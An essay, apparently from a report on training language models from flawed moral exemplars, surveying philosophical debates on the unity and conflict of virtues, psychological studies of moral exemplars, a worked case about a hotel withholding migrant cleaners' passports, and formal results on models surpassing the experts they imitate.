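John Duns Scotus, a generation after Aquinas, treated the virtues as more independent of one another than Aquinas had. *Capreolus on the Unity of the Virtues* (2019) describes his case and the reply made about a century later by John Capreolus, a follower of Aquinas. Scotus agreed that a completely moral person needs all the virtues. But he held that the will is free to ignore the intellect, so someone could have a settled habit of judging rightly and never choose accordingly. He also compared the virtues to the senses. A person with perfect sight and poor hearing has imperfect senses overall, but the poor hearing doesn't impair the sight. Similarly, an intemperate person could have complete fortitude. Each virtue, on his view, has its own kind of prudence.

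Capreolus rejected the comparison between virtues and senses because sight doesn't rely on hearing, whereas temperance and justice constantly affect each other, since lust leads people to treat others unjustly. He also thought Scotus had confused prudence with general moral knowledge. Prudence concerns what to do here and now, and Capreolus argued that nobody could keep making such judgements without their will changing in response.

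Capreolus is probably right about how people usually behave, but that may not refute Scotus. *Aquinas, Scotus, and the Fragmentation of Virtuous Character* notes that Scotus was mainly denying that one virtue *necessarily* brings another, and that he showed little interest in what tends to happen.

Scotus and Capreolus would also describe Jefferson differently. On Scotus's view, Jefferson could have judged slavery correctly and simply failed to choose accordingly. Capreolus would say that Jefferson, who called slavery despotism in a book and went on enslaving people, had the general knowledge but never fully reached the judgement that he should free these particular people now. A model trained on the book gets only the general knowledge, so on Capreolus's view it would still have to learn from someone else how to judge a particular case.

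### The argument from competing considerations

The philosopher John McDowell makes the most influential modern argument for the unity of the virtues in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He begins with kindness, which he treats as a reliable sensitivity to what a situation requires, a bit like a capacity for perception.

1. A genuine virtue leads only to right conduct.
2. Kindness involves proper attention to other people's feelings. Sometimes, however, the fact that should decide the matter is that somebody has a right, even though respecting it will upset someone else.
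3. A kind person must therefore notice rights as well as feelings, and must be able to tell when a right should prevail. But that ability is the sensitivity that makes up fairness.
4. There is no limit to which moral considerations can turn up together in one situation.
5. So nobody can fully have one virtue without having all of them.

Suppose a teacher raises a struggling pupil's mark to spare the pupil's feelings, and another pupil loses a scholarship as a result. The teacher has been gentle but, on this argument, not fully kind, because a fully kind person would have seen that the other pupil's claim came first. McDowell concludes that the names of the virtues refer to different uses of one complex sensitivity, which is close to Socrates' comparison of the virtues to parts of a piece of gold.

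Under this argument, an act need not call on every virtue. As Bailey explains, a commander can be brave in a battle where generosity never comes up. But a person may lack a virtue without ever facing a situation that would reveal the lack, so the test is whether the commander would have known how a need for generosity changed what courage required.

Bailey reports Gary Watson's 1984 objection that, although a generous person needs to understand justice wherever it affects what generosity requires, it doesn't follow that they must understand justice in cases that have nothing to do with generosity. Bailey accepts the logic but thinks it changes little, because cases involving both virtues are so common and it would be strange to understand justice only in those cases.

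The argument also describes perfect virtue, and gives little indication of how far an imperfect person falls short of it. Suppose that ten other kinds of consideration can override kindness, and that each does so, independently, in 5 per cent of cases. Someone sensitive to nine of the ten would act rightly 95 per cent of the time, while someone sensitive to none would do so about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). A person with one blind spot can therefore be close to fully kind, and Bailey would let us call such a person kind while treating complete possession of the virtue as an ideal. But the remaining errors won't fall evenly on everyone. If the abolitionist overlooks only claims made by women, all of those errors will wrong women.

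McDowell also claims that no set of rules captures this sensitivity. However carefully someone wrote the rules, applying them mechanically would sometimes give a result that struck the writer as wrong. A table of verdicts would have the same defect. This is a serious obstacle to writing a moral code but a smaller one to training a language model, which learns from a vast number of particular cases.

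The other claim is that nobody can see a situation exactly as a virtuous person sees it and still act badly, which rules out Scotus's person of perfect judgement and bad will. When courage requires someone to stay, the brave person stops counting the danger as a reason to leave, rather than weighing it against the reasons for staying. McDowell calls this silencing. Someone who runs away may know in a sense that staying is right, but the desire to escape has clouded that knowledge.

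### Unity of knowledge without unity of character

In *Moral Psychology and the Unity of the Virtues*, Susan Wolf (2007) tentatively defends a qualified thesis that virtue essentially involves evaluative knowledge, or knowledge of what matters. This knowledge is holistic, meaning that its parts depend on the whole. A generous person, for instance, has to know what money is worth beside friendship, comfort and other people's needs, and a brave person needs much the same knowledge to tell which causes justify a risk. So having one virtue perfectly requires the knowledge that every other virtue requires. But it doesn't require having those other virtues, because someone may know that a cause is worth a risk and still be too frightened to take it.

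This view fits ordinary observation better than full unity does, since it allows for wise cowards. But the holism needs its qualification about perfect possession. If people had to know how much everything mattered before they could know how much any one thing did, nobody would know that a child's life matters more than a merchant's profit. Plenty of people know that while being confused about the value of animals or art.

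### A test on one petition

Las Casas's proposal to replace Taíno miners with African slaves makes it hard to call his compassion complete. The decision involved both the Taíno's need and the Africans' claims, but he saw only the Taíno's need. On McDowell's argument, he therefore lacked the full virtue of compassion in 1516, not just a separate virtue of justice towards Africans. Watson's exception doesn't apply, because it covers only failures in situations where compassion plays no part.

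On Wolf's account, it matters why Las Casas went wrong. If he believed that the Africans on sale were lawful captives, his mistake was partly about facts, and he may have known well enough what mattered. His later change of mind supports this, since it came largely from learning new facts. But part of his mistake was about value, because he accepted that a just war could make anyone a lawful slave. He had also seen what the mines did to the Taíno, which was a reason to send nobody else there, unless he believed that Africans would survive the work. So his knowledge of what mattered was incomplete, as well as his knowledge of the facts.

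Bailey would count even the factual mistake against him, because a virtue has to achieve its aim, and good intentions aren't enough for that. She argues that full virtue required knowing that slavery was wrong, even when hardly anyone knew it. The philosopher Michael Slote worries that this would leave our ancestors with no virtues at all. Bailey answers that they could have virtues in part, so a defender of slavery might still deserve to be called loyal or brave.

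These verdicts are all about Las Casas and don't show anything wrong with his argument that people who had attacked nobody could not be lawful slaves. An argument can be sound even if the person making it doesn't see everything it implies. His was as good before he applied it to Africans as it was afterwards, and a reader in 1516 could have seen that it applied to them even though he did not.

### Courage in bad people

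Protagoras's example of people who are brave but unjust is still the most common counterexample to the unity of the virtues. Philippa Foot discussed one such person in her essay *Virtues and Vices* (1978), a murderer who takes a serious risk to commit the crime. She held that courage is a virtue but doesn't operate as one in the murderer, just as a poison is still a poison where it doesn't act as one.

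In *The Virtues* (1977), Peter Geach called the unity thesis odious because it implies that anyone with one plain vice has no virtues. But he also denied that facing danger for an evil cause is a virtue. He thought the other virtues depend on courage more than courage depends on them, because showing that someone lacks courage can defeat the claim that they have any other virtue. For instance, a compassionate person who fears bullies will let the bullies' victims down.

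Much of the later argument is about a Nazi whose bravery makes him better at serving his cause. According to Bailey, Daniel Jacobson is willing to call this man courageous and, in a limited sense, admirable. Zagzebski reaches a similar view by comparing him to a cellist who switches to a better technique. The cellist sounds worse at first but will eventually play better than someone who kept the old method. Likewise, the Nazi would be better than a well-meaning coward if somebody could redirect his bravery. Bailey replies that a trait isn't a virtue now just because of what it might contribute after a change of heart. She admits that no argument is decisive and that the question comes down to intuition.

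This dispute matters less for choosing exemplars than it seems to, because the strongest counterexamples to unity concern the traits that a model learning to judge needs least. Those traits, such as courage and self-control, help people carry out whatever aims they have, so villains can easily have them too. The insights in the table are different. Seeing that slavery is wrong involves knowing something about enslaved people, and it is less useful for defending slavery than for opposing it.

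Rosalind Hursthouse has used our everyday reactions to defend the unity of the virtues. If we learn that a man who ran into a burning building to save a stranger is a rapist, we are surprised, and she thinks this shows that we don't really believe the virtues are separate. The blog post *What's up with the unity of the virtues?* replies that a correlation between the virtues is enough to explain our surprise. If Bob can deadlift twice as much as Joe, we expect him to win at arm wrestling too and would be surprised if he lost, but nobody concludes that strength is one indivisible thing. That seems right, and it also explains why people who have met many hypocrites are less surprised than Hursthouse.

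### Room for error, and virtues in pieces

In *Disunity of Virtue*, Gopal Sreenivasan (2009) rejects the premise that a genuine virtue leads only to right conduct. Sreenivasan argues that the premise presupposes an impossible set of virtues, one that completely protects its owner from moral error. One reason is that some moral considerations fall outside what any virtue is characteristically sensitive to, so even a person with every virtue could overlook them. If the whole set can't guarantee right conduct, then demanding that guarantee can't show that someone with one virtue must have all the others.

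A defender could claim instead that each extra virtue makes errors rarer. That is plausible, but it makes the unity of the virtues a matter of degree, and some errors would remain. Neera Badhwar argues in *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue* (2014) that even the rare people who are virtuous in all their everyday dealings are bound to hold some false theories about government, law, markets or drugs, which mislead them when they vote, teach or sit on a jury.

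According to a review of his 2006 book *A Theory of Virtue* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Robert Adams holds that virtues come in modules, which are separate dispositions for distinct sorts of situation. Physical courage and moral courage are two such modules. In *Comments on Intelligent Virtue* (2015), Adams compares a soldier who accepts a danger he could run from with a cancer patient who deals well with a danger nobody could run from. We call both of them brave, but Adams sees no good reason to suppose that the ability to do one brings the ability to do the other.

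Adams criticizes Julia Annas, who argues in *Intelligent Virtue* that nobody can learn the virtues one at a time. She points out that a child learning to be generous also has to learn fairness, so as not to give away other people's things, and has to learn to notice what the recipient wants. Adams cites the largest study ever done of moral education, which concentrated on honesty in children in grades five to eight. It found very little correlation between honesty in one type of situation and honesty in others. He thinks this is because lying, stealing and cheating on a test are wrong for different reasons, so avoiding each takes different perceptions and motives.

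The study is better evidence about conduct than about judgement, because a child who cheats on a test may know that cheating is wrong. If Adams's explanation is correct, however, it also applies to judgement, because someone who understood exactly why stealing is wrong would still have to learn separately what is wrong with cheating. In Annas's example, though, the child can't understand generosity without some idea of what belongs to whom. So only some moral lessons seem to depend on one another.

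Bailey describes this unevenness in terms of how closely virtues are related. Kindness, generosity and compassion are closely related because each requires a person to understand what others feel or need. Justice is less closely related to kindness, and people who want to show that virtues can separate usually pick pairs like this. Even a single virtue can have loosely related parts. Someone who sends a large cheque to Oxfam every year may have no particular feeling for what its recipients need, but would still show plenty of generosity. On this account, a developer could expect a compassionate figure to be a fair guide to generosity, but should check separately for justice.

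### Unity within a domain

Badhwar offers the best-known compromise. She thinks the classical argument wrongly assumes that practical wisdom covers a whole life. A judge can be wise in the courtroom but foolish as a parent. Badhwar points out that Aristotle himself mentions people who are cowards in war but face the loss of their money calmly. If these people have any practical wisdom about danger, it does not extend to war.

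Her 1996 article "The Limited Unity of Virtue", which *What's up with the unity of the virtues?* quotes, made three claims. Virtue in one domain doesn't bring virtue in any other. It does exclude vice and ignorance in *most* others, so a person who is kind and just to her friends can't be vicious to everyone else, or ignorant of the basic elements of everyone else's good. Within a domain, each virtue requires the rest, so if she is kind to her friends, she must also be just, generous, temperate and brave where they are concerned. A domain is any area of practical concern that someone can psychologically isolate from other concerns and that is important enough to justify talk of wisdom and virtue.

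Limited unity matches the table of historical figures better than either extreme does. Stanton understood women's claims with great clarity but had contempt for black and immigrant men, a combination that limited unity allows and that is hard to explain under full unity. The second claim is also useful to someone selecting exemplars. A person who deeply understands one group's suffering must know something about what human beings need, and that knowledge also applies to other groups.

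But "most" allows very large exceptions. A slaveholder could be decent in most of his domains, to his family, neighbours, creditors and guests, and still be vicious to the people he enslaved. The claim about virtues within a domain is doubtful too. The blog post describes a hypothetical person who is dedicated to rescuing people from danger but has no patience with their feelings, and so is brave but unkind towards the same people. Badhwar might treat rescue and comfort as two domains, but if every counterexample leads to a new boundary, the theory no longer rules much out.

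Domains also overlap. Bailey notes that being fair to friends can require knowing what non-friends deserve, for example when dividing something between friends and non-friends. The abolitionist would have faced this problem soon after emancipation, when deciding whether a freed woman's pay belonged to her or to her husband. That question involves both freedom from slavery and the rights of wives, and the abolitionist could easily get it wrong despite a lifetime of work against slavery.

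### The reply from full unity

Christopher Toner thinks the compromises concede too much. In *The Full Unity of the Virtues* (2014), he argues that the main arguments for a merely partial unity fail and that something like the classical doctrine remains defensible, though he doesn't claim to prove it true.

Toner objects to limited unity, arguing that some concerns don't belong to any particular domain. Badhwar herself had written that a person can't have any virtue without the concern to lead a good life and be a good person. It is hard to see how that concern could operate at work but not at home. On this view, someone who is warm to colleagues but cold to their own child seems to have something less than the virtue of compassion, even at work.

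Another compromise is that having one virtue requires only decency in the areas of the others, so a just person couldn't be cruel but needn't be especially kind. The difficulty is that some decent people do the right thing only by overcoming a contrary desire. They will sometimes lose that struggle, and then the virtue they were supposed to have in full will fail too. They are also less likely to notice what a situation requires. A person who helps reluctantly, for example, will tend to miss that someone needs help.

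Critics say that full unity of the virtues would require people to acquire them all at once. Aquinas partly accepted this. He argued that everyday life calls for different virtues together, so a person who practises one will either practise the others alongside it or form bad habits that spoil prudence. Toner also rejects the criticism, but he modifies the classical thesis by suggesting that unity might hold only among the cardinal virtues. In that case, nobody could be fully just without courage, though a just person might well lack wit.

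That modification deals with trivial counterexamples, but not with the figures in the table. Most of their failings are failures of justice, which is a cardinal virtue on every list. Toner would have to say that none of Las Casas in 1516, Jefferson, Mill or Stanton was fully just, brave or temperate. This is acceptable as a description of an ideal, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much to learn from these figures.

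### What a model needs from an exemplar

Applied to the abolitionist, the positions allow a developer to take different things.

| Position | What has to come together | What the abolitionist offers |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle and Aquinas | All the moral virtues, through practical wisdom | A good impulse that still needs wisdom to guide it |
| Scotus | Each virtue and its own kind of prudence | Possibly complete judgement about slavery |
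| McDowell | One sensitivity to every moral consideration | Judgements that hold until a woman's claim affects the case |
| Wolf | Knowledge of what matters | Part of that knowledge, for others to complete |
| Adams | Only what one sort of situation requires | A sound module for one sort of wrong |
| Badhwar | The virtues within a domain | Sound judgement about slavery, and a basic grasp of most people's good |
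| Toner | At least the cardinal virtues | Something short of full justice |

Most of these philosophers describe what it takes to be a good person, and a model may not need to be one. *A theory of virtue* (Adams, 2010) treats the evaluation of character and the evaluation of actions as separate parts of ethics. A model that people consult for moral advice has to evaluate actions well. It needs correct judgements and good reasons for them, so the arguments about knowledge matter most for such a model.

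The argument from competing considerations applies fully to models. A model that has learned exactly what the abolitionist knew will mishandle the freed woman's pay for the same reason the abolitionist would. Wolf's holism also applies, as does Aquinas's claim that moral principles depend on one another, at least for conclusions that use the mistaken principle. On the other side, Sreenivasan's case for unavoidable error and the part of Adams's view that concerns reasons apply to models too.

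If we read the arguments for unity as claims about knowledge, they give some support to combining exemplars. They imply that no single flawed figure knows everything a good judge needs to know, but they allow that knowledge to come from several people. The suffragist, for example, knew things the abolitionist didn't. But the arguments also imply that the learner has to combine what the two knew. A model that consulted the abolitionist about slavery and the suffragist about women would have no good answer to a question about both.

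Other arguments concern motive and may not apply to a language model. Foot's murderer, Geach's claim that the other virtues depend on courage, and Toner's reluctant helpers all involve people who must overcome fear or desire. The second step of the classical argument, that vice makes bad ends look good, also relies on appetites that a model may not have. Aquinas himself thought that purely intellectual virtues, such as mastery of geometry, could exist apart from one another and from good character. McDowell believes that desire is what clouds judgement. If he is right, his reason for denying that anyone could judge perfectly and act badly may not hold for a system without desires.

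Motives still matter in two ways. Jefferson lived off the labour of the people he enslaved, and this probably influenced his suspicion that they were inferior. A model can learn that suspicion from his book even though it doesn't profit from slavery. Motives also matter when a model has to act on its judgement or stand by it. A model that gives the right verdict when asked neutrally, but drops it as soon as a user objects, has a weakness much like cowardice, and better moral knowledge alone won't fix it.

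Developers can get the most from this debate by examining an exemplar's reasons separately from the exemplar. One test is to state the reason behind an insight in full and apply it to the people the exemplar overlooked. If it leads to the right conclusion about them, the exemplar merely failed to apply it widely enough, and a model can learn the reason without the failing. Las Casas's argument for the Taíno passes this test because it also applied to enslaved Africans, as he eventually recognized.

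Mill's principle of liberty is harder to separate from his failings. He defended liberty as a means of improvement through free and equal discussion, and he excluded peoples he thought incapable of such discussion. His exclusion of Indians therefore follows from his own reason for liberty, combined with a false belief about them. A developer would have to correct that belief as well as delete the sentence about barbarians. Stanton's writings contain some reasons that can be separated from her prejudices and some that can't. The declaration she helped write at Seneca Falls held that all men and women are created equal, which covers the black and immigrant men she later disparaged. Her 1869 complaint that ignorant men would make laws for educated women also supports votes for women, but only for some of them, and it fails the test.

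## Checking whether strengths taken from different people fit together

Las Casas's argument about just war and the Seneca Falls declaration can both go into one model because they don't contradict each other. Strengths of character are harder to combine. A developer might want both Lay's bluntness in condemning slaveholders and the tact that keeps people listening, but people with a lot of one often seem to have less of the other. Some philosophers think this is more than an accident of temperament, and that certain virtues can't fully coexist in one character.

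### Virtues that compete

A. D. M. Walker gives a short argument for this view in *The incompatibility of the virtues* (1993). Sometimes a person can be truthful only by being less tactful, as when a friend asks a question and the straightforward answer will hurt her. Giving that answer is more truthful, but evading the question is more tactful, and nobody can do both. So the more truthful a person is, the less tactful they must be, at least to some extent, and the same is true of many other pairs of virtues.

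This argument doesn't depend on facts about human psychology, so if it works, it applies to a language model as much as to a person. It assumes that two virtues can call for different acts in the same situation, and that people have a virtue to the degree that they exercise it.

Even if both assumptions are right, the conflict may be small. Suppose an adviser takes 100 questions, and a straight answer would hurt someone in only 10 of them. If the adviser handles the other 90 truthfully and tactfully and gives a straight answer to *k* of the 10, they are truthful 90 + *k* times and tactful 100 − *k* times. The total is always 190, so any gain in truthfulness is a loss of tact, but the adviser still scores at least 90 on each.

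Michael Slote argues more broadly in *The Impossibility of Perfection* (2011) that nobody can be perfectly virtuous, because some virtues necessarily work against each other. According to Samantha Vice's review, he calls frankness and tact "partial values" because acting on either is less than ideal, since tact requires giving up some honesty and frankness some kindness. He thinks the same of prudence and adventurousness.

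The proposal is compatible with this conclusion because it only requires the model to have better judgement than its sources. Slote's idea of a dependent value matters more in practice. Conscientiousness, for example, is a virtue only in someone whose values are reasonably humane. A developer who takes persistence from one exemplar and aims from another therefore has to be sure that the model has learned those aims. Stanton's persistence would be an asset in a model that had learned Douglass's view of who should vote, but a liability if the model had learned her view instead.

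In *Moral Saints*, Wolf (1982) describes a moral saint, a person whose every action is as morally good as possible, whether out of love for others or out of duty. She argues that having all the moral virtues to an extreme degree will crowd out the saint's other good qualities. Some require time the saint doesn't have. For example, a person who is always raising money for Oxfam has no time to practise the oboe. Others clash with the saint's outlook. A sarcastic wit takes a resigned view of people's faults, while a saint has to look for the best in everyone. The saint must be "very, very nice", and Wolf worries that such a person will be dull-witted or humourless.

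Most of these clashes are between moral and nonmoral qualities, so they don't show that moral strengths exclude one another. But Wolf's saint is also very reluctant to judge people negatively, which would be a problem for the proposal. Lay's insight involved a harsh judgement of respectable neighbours, and Banneker's letter accused a famous man of hypocrisy. A model that had learned to give everyone the benefit of the doubt might learn little from either man.

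### Conflicts between acts and conflicts between traits

A doctor can tell one patient bluntly that he will die without an operation, and break similar news slowly to another who is terrified. The doctor can't speak both ways to the same patient at once, but can still have both traits. On this view, the conflict is between acts, and the doctor uses practical wisdom to decide which trait to show. Aristotle's followers add that one choice is right overall, and that a person who makes it is no less virtuous for rejecting the alternative.

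Some conflicts may also come from a crude idea of what each virtue requires. Vice points out that tact could be a gentle way of being honest. Bryan (2013), in *A Feminist Defense of the Unity of the Virtues*, likewise objects that Slote never asks whether frankness and tact seem to conflict because we misunderstand what they require. Banneker was both tactful and frank with Jefferson, apologizing for the liberty of writing before he accused him.

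This also weakens A. D. M. Walker's second assumption. A generous person who refuses money to a swindler exercises less generosity that day but isn't less generous. If tact doesn't call for evasion when a friend needs the truth, then someone who answers directly is no less tactful. Walker anticipated objections that the assumption is too simple, and defended it. It seems safest for vices of excess, since someone who evades every painful question does have less truthfulness than they should.

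Slote replies that a person who alternates between two partial values still misses out on something. This is plausible for security and adventure, because someone who stays at home misses the trip. It is less clear what a friend loses by telling a painful truth gently.

Virtues that look opposed may support each other. Bailey notes that temperance, which holds people back, has much in common with patience, and that courage, which pushes them forward, has much in common with fortitude. Patience and fortitude are also close, since both involve knowing how to wait. The patience a model learns from one exemplar may therefore overlap with the courage it learns from another.

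Wolf's critics respond with examples of real people. In *Saints*, Adams (1984) says that saints such as Gandhi have often offended people by being very truthful instead of very nice. In *What Moral Saints Look Like*, Carbonell (2009) describes Paul Farmer, an American doctor who built a clinic in rural Haiti and helped found the charity Partners in Health. He slept no more than four hours a night and took no salary. He also had an acerbic wit, cursed other people's inaction and paid bribes at checkpoints to reach his patients. One Christmas he gift-wrapped a six-pack of beer for a homeless alcoholic he was treating.

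Farmer is a good counterexample to the claim that great moral commitment makes people bland. Carbonell's evidence comes from a celebrated book that may flatter him, but her explanation is still useful. Farmer wanted to help sick people and did not think of this as a project of being moral. Much of what is irritating about Wolf's saint comes from the wish to be as good as possible, and a person can do a great deal of good without that wish.

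### One trait behind an insight and a failing

Even if virtues don't exclude one another, the same trait might produce both a strength and a failing. Single-mindedness is the most likely example. It helps a reformer ignore ridicule and keep going for decades, but it might also lead the reformer to see the victims of other wrongs as a distraction. If so, a developer who weakened the trait to remove the failing would also lose some of the strength.

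Some of the historical figures fit this explanation. In 1516 Las Casas was looking for any way to relieve the Taíno and gave little thought to the people who would replace them. Stanton attacked black and immigrant men when an amendment put black men's votes ahead of women's. Bailey mentions that Gandhi seems to have controlled his sons' lives too closely. Perhaps he demanded of them the same discipline he demanded of himself, which people admire as fortitude.

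Other cases fit badly. Jefferson profited from his failing, and he was not single-minded about ending slavery. Mill's view of empire was common among liberals who lacked his insight about women. Lay was as single-minded as anyone in the table, yet he cared about slaves, animals, women and condemned prisoners.

A few striking cases can't show whether a strength and a flaw share a cause or occur together by coincidence. To find out, researchers would first need to compare reformers with similar people of the same time and place who lacked their insight. If seven in ten reformers held a prejudice, and so did seven in ten of their neighbours, the conventions of the time are enough to explain it. If the insight and the prejudice shared a cause, the prejudice should be more common among reformers than among their neighbours, or at least more common among the most single-minded reformers than among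 the rest.

Single-mindedness would be hard to measure fairly. Anyone who knows about Stanton's speeches of 1869 will be tempted to rate her as single-minded because of them. Raters should therefore work from letters about unrelated matters, such as money or friendships, without knowing who wrote them.

Another test is how a person changes over a lifetime. If zeal causes a failing, the failing should fade when the zeal does. Las Casas is evidence against this, because he turned against African slavery while still campaigning for Indigenous Americans. Stanton's contempt for uneducated voters outlasted the fight over the Fifteenth Amendment by more than twenty years.

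The way people become famous can also create a false pattern. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 100 have exceptional drive and 100 have exceptionally broad sympathies, and that the two are unrelated, so 10 people have both. If everyone with at least one of these qualities becomes famous and no one else does, there are 190 famous people. Only 10 of the 100 driven people have broad sympathies, while all of the other 90 do. Someone who read all 190 biographies would conclude that drive makes people narrow, although the two qualities are unrelated in the whole population. To avoid this mistake, researchers would need to include people who didn't become famous.

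Nobody appears to have done such a study, so the common-cause explanation is plausible for a few figures but unproven in general. Even where it is true of a person, it may not be true of a model trained on that person's writing. Single-mindedness presumably narrows people's concern partly because their time and attention are limited, and a model can learn the resulting arguments without spending a lifetime on one campaign. But it could still learn the narrowness directly if the writings dismiss other people's claims.

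### What studies of exemplars have found

Psychological studies of admired people give some evidence about which strengths occur together. For *Some Do Care* (1992), Anne Colby and William Damon interviewed 23 Americans with long records of moral commitment. They worked out the selection criteria with scholars and religious thinkers, and these included a willingness to risk one's own interests and a realistic humility. Many of the 23 combined great certainty about their principles with a readiness to learn from others. Virginia Durr, for instance, grew up accepting segregation in Alabama and later campaigned against it.

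That is encouraging for anyone who wants conviction and open-mindedness in one model. But the researchers chose these people partly for their humility, so it isn't surprising that they had it. The psychologist Lawrence Walker points out in *Moral Personality Exemplified* (2006) that the study also had no comparison group. Ordinary people might be just as certain of their principles.

Walker and Jeremy Frimer therefore compared 50 Canadians who had won national awards with 50 people who matched them demographically. Half of the winners had received the Medal of Bravery for risking their lives to save someone, and half had received the Caring Canadian Award for exceptional care of others, usually over many years. Everyone filled in a personality questionnaire, listed their personal goals and told their life story in a long interview, which the researchers coded for themes. Personality helped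 predict who had won an award even after the researchers accounted for how advanced each person's moral reasoning was.

Two of the themes are *agency*, the drive to achieve things and have influence, and *communion*, concern for other people and closeness to them. Psychologists often treat them as competing motives. *A Few Things Moral Exemplars Have Shown Me about Character* (Walker, 2016) reports that the award winners showed 68 per cent more agency than the comparison group and 82 per cent more communion. The brave and the caring exemplars each exceeded their own comparison groups on both motives. A later analysis of the same interviews found that the winners, unlike the comparison group, also linked the two motives within single thoughts more often than chance would predict.

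Both kinds of exemplar also more often described bad events as leading to something good, recalled more secure relationships in childhood, and mentioned far more people who had helped them. But the caring exemplars scored higher than the brave ones on seven measures, including nurturance, optimism and early awareness of other people's needs. So exemplars seem to fit several profiles that share some core features, rather than a single profile.

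The results call for caution because each group had only 25 people, and one rescue reveals less about a person's character than years of volunteering. The interviews also took place after the awards, and a public honour could easily change how someone tells their life story. Walker argues that an award would mostly change questionnaire answers, whereas the clear differences were in the deeper themes of the life stories, but this is not very convincing.

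Researchers later tested whether the whole pattern of a person's personality would identify them as an exemplar. They used cluster analysis, which groups people with similar scores without using information about who has won an award. In a 2012 study of caring exemplars and a 2013 study of brave ones, the analysis produced two groups, one mostly of exemplars and the other mostly of comparison participants. These results show that each kind of exemplar tends to differ from ordinary people. Because each study included only one kind, the results don't show whether caring and brave exemplars resemble each other.

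People's ideas of moral excellence vary too. Walker and Hennig (2004) asked 805 adults to list the attributes of just, brave or caring exemplars, then had two groups of students (401 and 240 people) rate and sort those attributes. The three ideals were rather different. A developer who asked the public for a single list of virtues could therefore get a mixture that doesn't describe any one person.

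Frimer and colleagues (2012) studied historical figures through texts, which makes their method the closest to what a language model does. They had 102 social scientists rate the moral character of influential people from *Time* magazine's lists. The researchers then compared the speeches and interviews of the top 15, such as Nelson Mandela and Mother Teresa, with those of the bottom 15, such as Adolf Hitler and Kim Jong Il. For each goal a figure expressed, they recorded whether it was an end in itself or a means to something else.

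According to Walker, the high-rated and low-rated figures both talked a great deal about power and achievement as means. The low-rated figures mostly wanted these to get more of the same, while the high-rated figures wanted them for other people's benefit. This suggests that ambition and concern for others, which seem opposed, can fit together when ambition serves that concern. It also suggests that people reveal in what they say which motive serves the other, so a model might learn this from their words, though public speeches also show how leaders wish to appear.

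None of these studies recorded the exemplars' blind spots. Aung San Suu Kyi, one of the highly rated figures, went to the International Court of Justice in 2019 to defend Myanmar against the charge of committing genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. People who share a profile of good motives may therefore still have poor judgement about some groups.

### When the learner is a model

Conflicts between strengths that come from scarce time mostly disappear in a model. Wolf's saint gives up the oboe for lack of time, but a model can help one person with a charity appeal and another with a sonata at the same moment. It can also be blunt in one conversation and gentle in the next. Traits may still interfere with one another inside the model.

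Strengths can still conflict within a single reply, because one reply can't both give a straight answer and avoid it. Choosing between them matters more for a model than for a person, because a model with too much tact misleads everyone who asks it a similar question, not just a few friends.

One pair to check is Lay and another Quaker, John Woolman, who both condemned slavery. In 1738 Lay went to a large Quaker meeting and ran a sword through a hollow book that held a bladder of red juice, spattering the slaveholders nearby with what looked like blood. Woolman spent much of the following decades visiting slaveholders at home and reasoning with them in private. A model trained on both would learn the same judgment of slavery from each man, but very different ways of expressing it.

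Suppose a hotel owner asks this model to write a notice telling migrant cleaners that the office will hold their passports "for safekeeping". Holding workers' passports can stop them from leaving, and investigators treat it as a warning sign of forced labour. Lay's example suggests denouncing the owner, while Woolman's suggests trying to persuade the owner to let the cleaners keep their passports.

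Much of this conflict goes away once the model considers what each strength requires. Frankness requires saying clearly that the cleaners must have their passports, but it doesn't require insults. Tact doesn't require hiding that view, and Woolman never hid his. So the model can decline to write the notice, explain why, and offer to write a different one announcing that the passports will be returned and that each cleaner will get a locker with a key.

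Then the owner answers that every hotel in town does this, and that a lecture will only send them to another chatbot. The model now has to choose between a gentle reply and a blunt one. It could ask how the cleaners get their passports when they need them, which might let the owner back down without embarrassment. Or it could tell the owner that the practice is wrong, may be illegal and has to stop today.

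Daniel Putman's *The Compatibility of Justice and Kindness* discusses A. D. M. Walker's earlier idea that a trait stops being a virtue if it "leads to violation of the minimal requirements of any other virtue". By that standard, the model can be kind to the owner in its tone, but it can't compromise by writing a softer version of the original notice, because helping the owner keep the passports would be unjust to the cleaners.

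The remaining choice, between a gentle reply and a blunt one, should depend on the facts. If the owner seems never to have thought about the matter, the gentle reply is more likely to get the passports back, and the cleaners lose little by it. If the owner has mentioned refusing a cleaner who asked for her passport, the model should be blunt, because every further polite exchange leaves her trapped for longer. Slote and an Aristotelian could agree on what the model should write, even though Slote would say that either reply gives up something of value and the Aristotelian would say that the right one gives up nothing.

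Neither Lay's book nor Woolman's journal explains when to use the other man's approach. A developer who simply combined the two would give the model both approaches but very little guidance on choosing between them. That guidance would have to come from people who used both and gave their reasons, or from worked cases like this one.

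## What is proved about models trained on experts with different weaknesses

A model trained on several people can sometimes do better than the best of them, and researchers have proved when some of these cases occur. But it might do no better, even if the people's strengths fit together. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training language models, states the usual view that an imitator "can, at best, become as good as the demonstrator". The two reformers seemed to confirm this, since a model trained on both did no better than either.

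### What it means to surpass the experts

The formal definition of transcendence comes from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*. They call the people whose answers make up the training data experts, however bad those answers are. An expert may answer the same question differently on different days, so they describe each expert by the probability of giving answer *y* to question *x*. A reward function *r*(*x*, *y*) assigns a score to every answer to every question, and *R* is the average score over a set of test questions. A model transcends its experts if

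*R*(model) > max *R*(expert *i*),

which means that its average score is higher than the best single expert's.

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, describes three standards for calling a model superhuman. The weak standard is to beat the average person, the strong standard is to beat the best person, and the "super-strong" standard is to beat, on each question, whoever is best at that question. Transcendence corresponds to the strong standard. A model that was right about both slavery and votes for women would transcend the two reformers, who are each right about one. It would not meet the super-strong standard, because on each question one of them already had the right answer.

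The proofs assume little about how answers are scored. The reward function must be fixed and the same for all the experts, and on every question it must give different scores to at least two answers. The model never sees the scores during training, so they are used only to evaluate the trained model. The theorems would therefore hold for a moral reward as well as for the result of a chess game, though there is no generally accepted moral reward.

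Because the definition compares averages, a model can transcend an expert and still do worse than that expert on some issues. Suppose an expert is always right about slavery and right 25 per cent of the time about each of two other issues, for an average of 50 per cent. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time about each of the three has transcended this expert, but it is wrong about slavery 30 per cent of the time.

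### Why plain imitation cannot do it

Zhang and colleagues consider an ideal learner with unlimited data and the ability to fit any pattern. Each question in its training data gets an answer from an expert picked at random, with every expert equally likely. The penalty for wrong predictions then leads the model to give each answer the average of the probabilities that the *k* experts give it. Its score is therefore the average of their scores:

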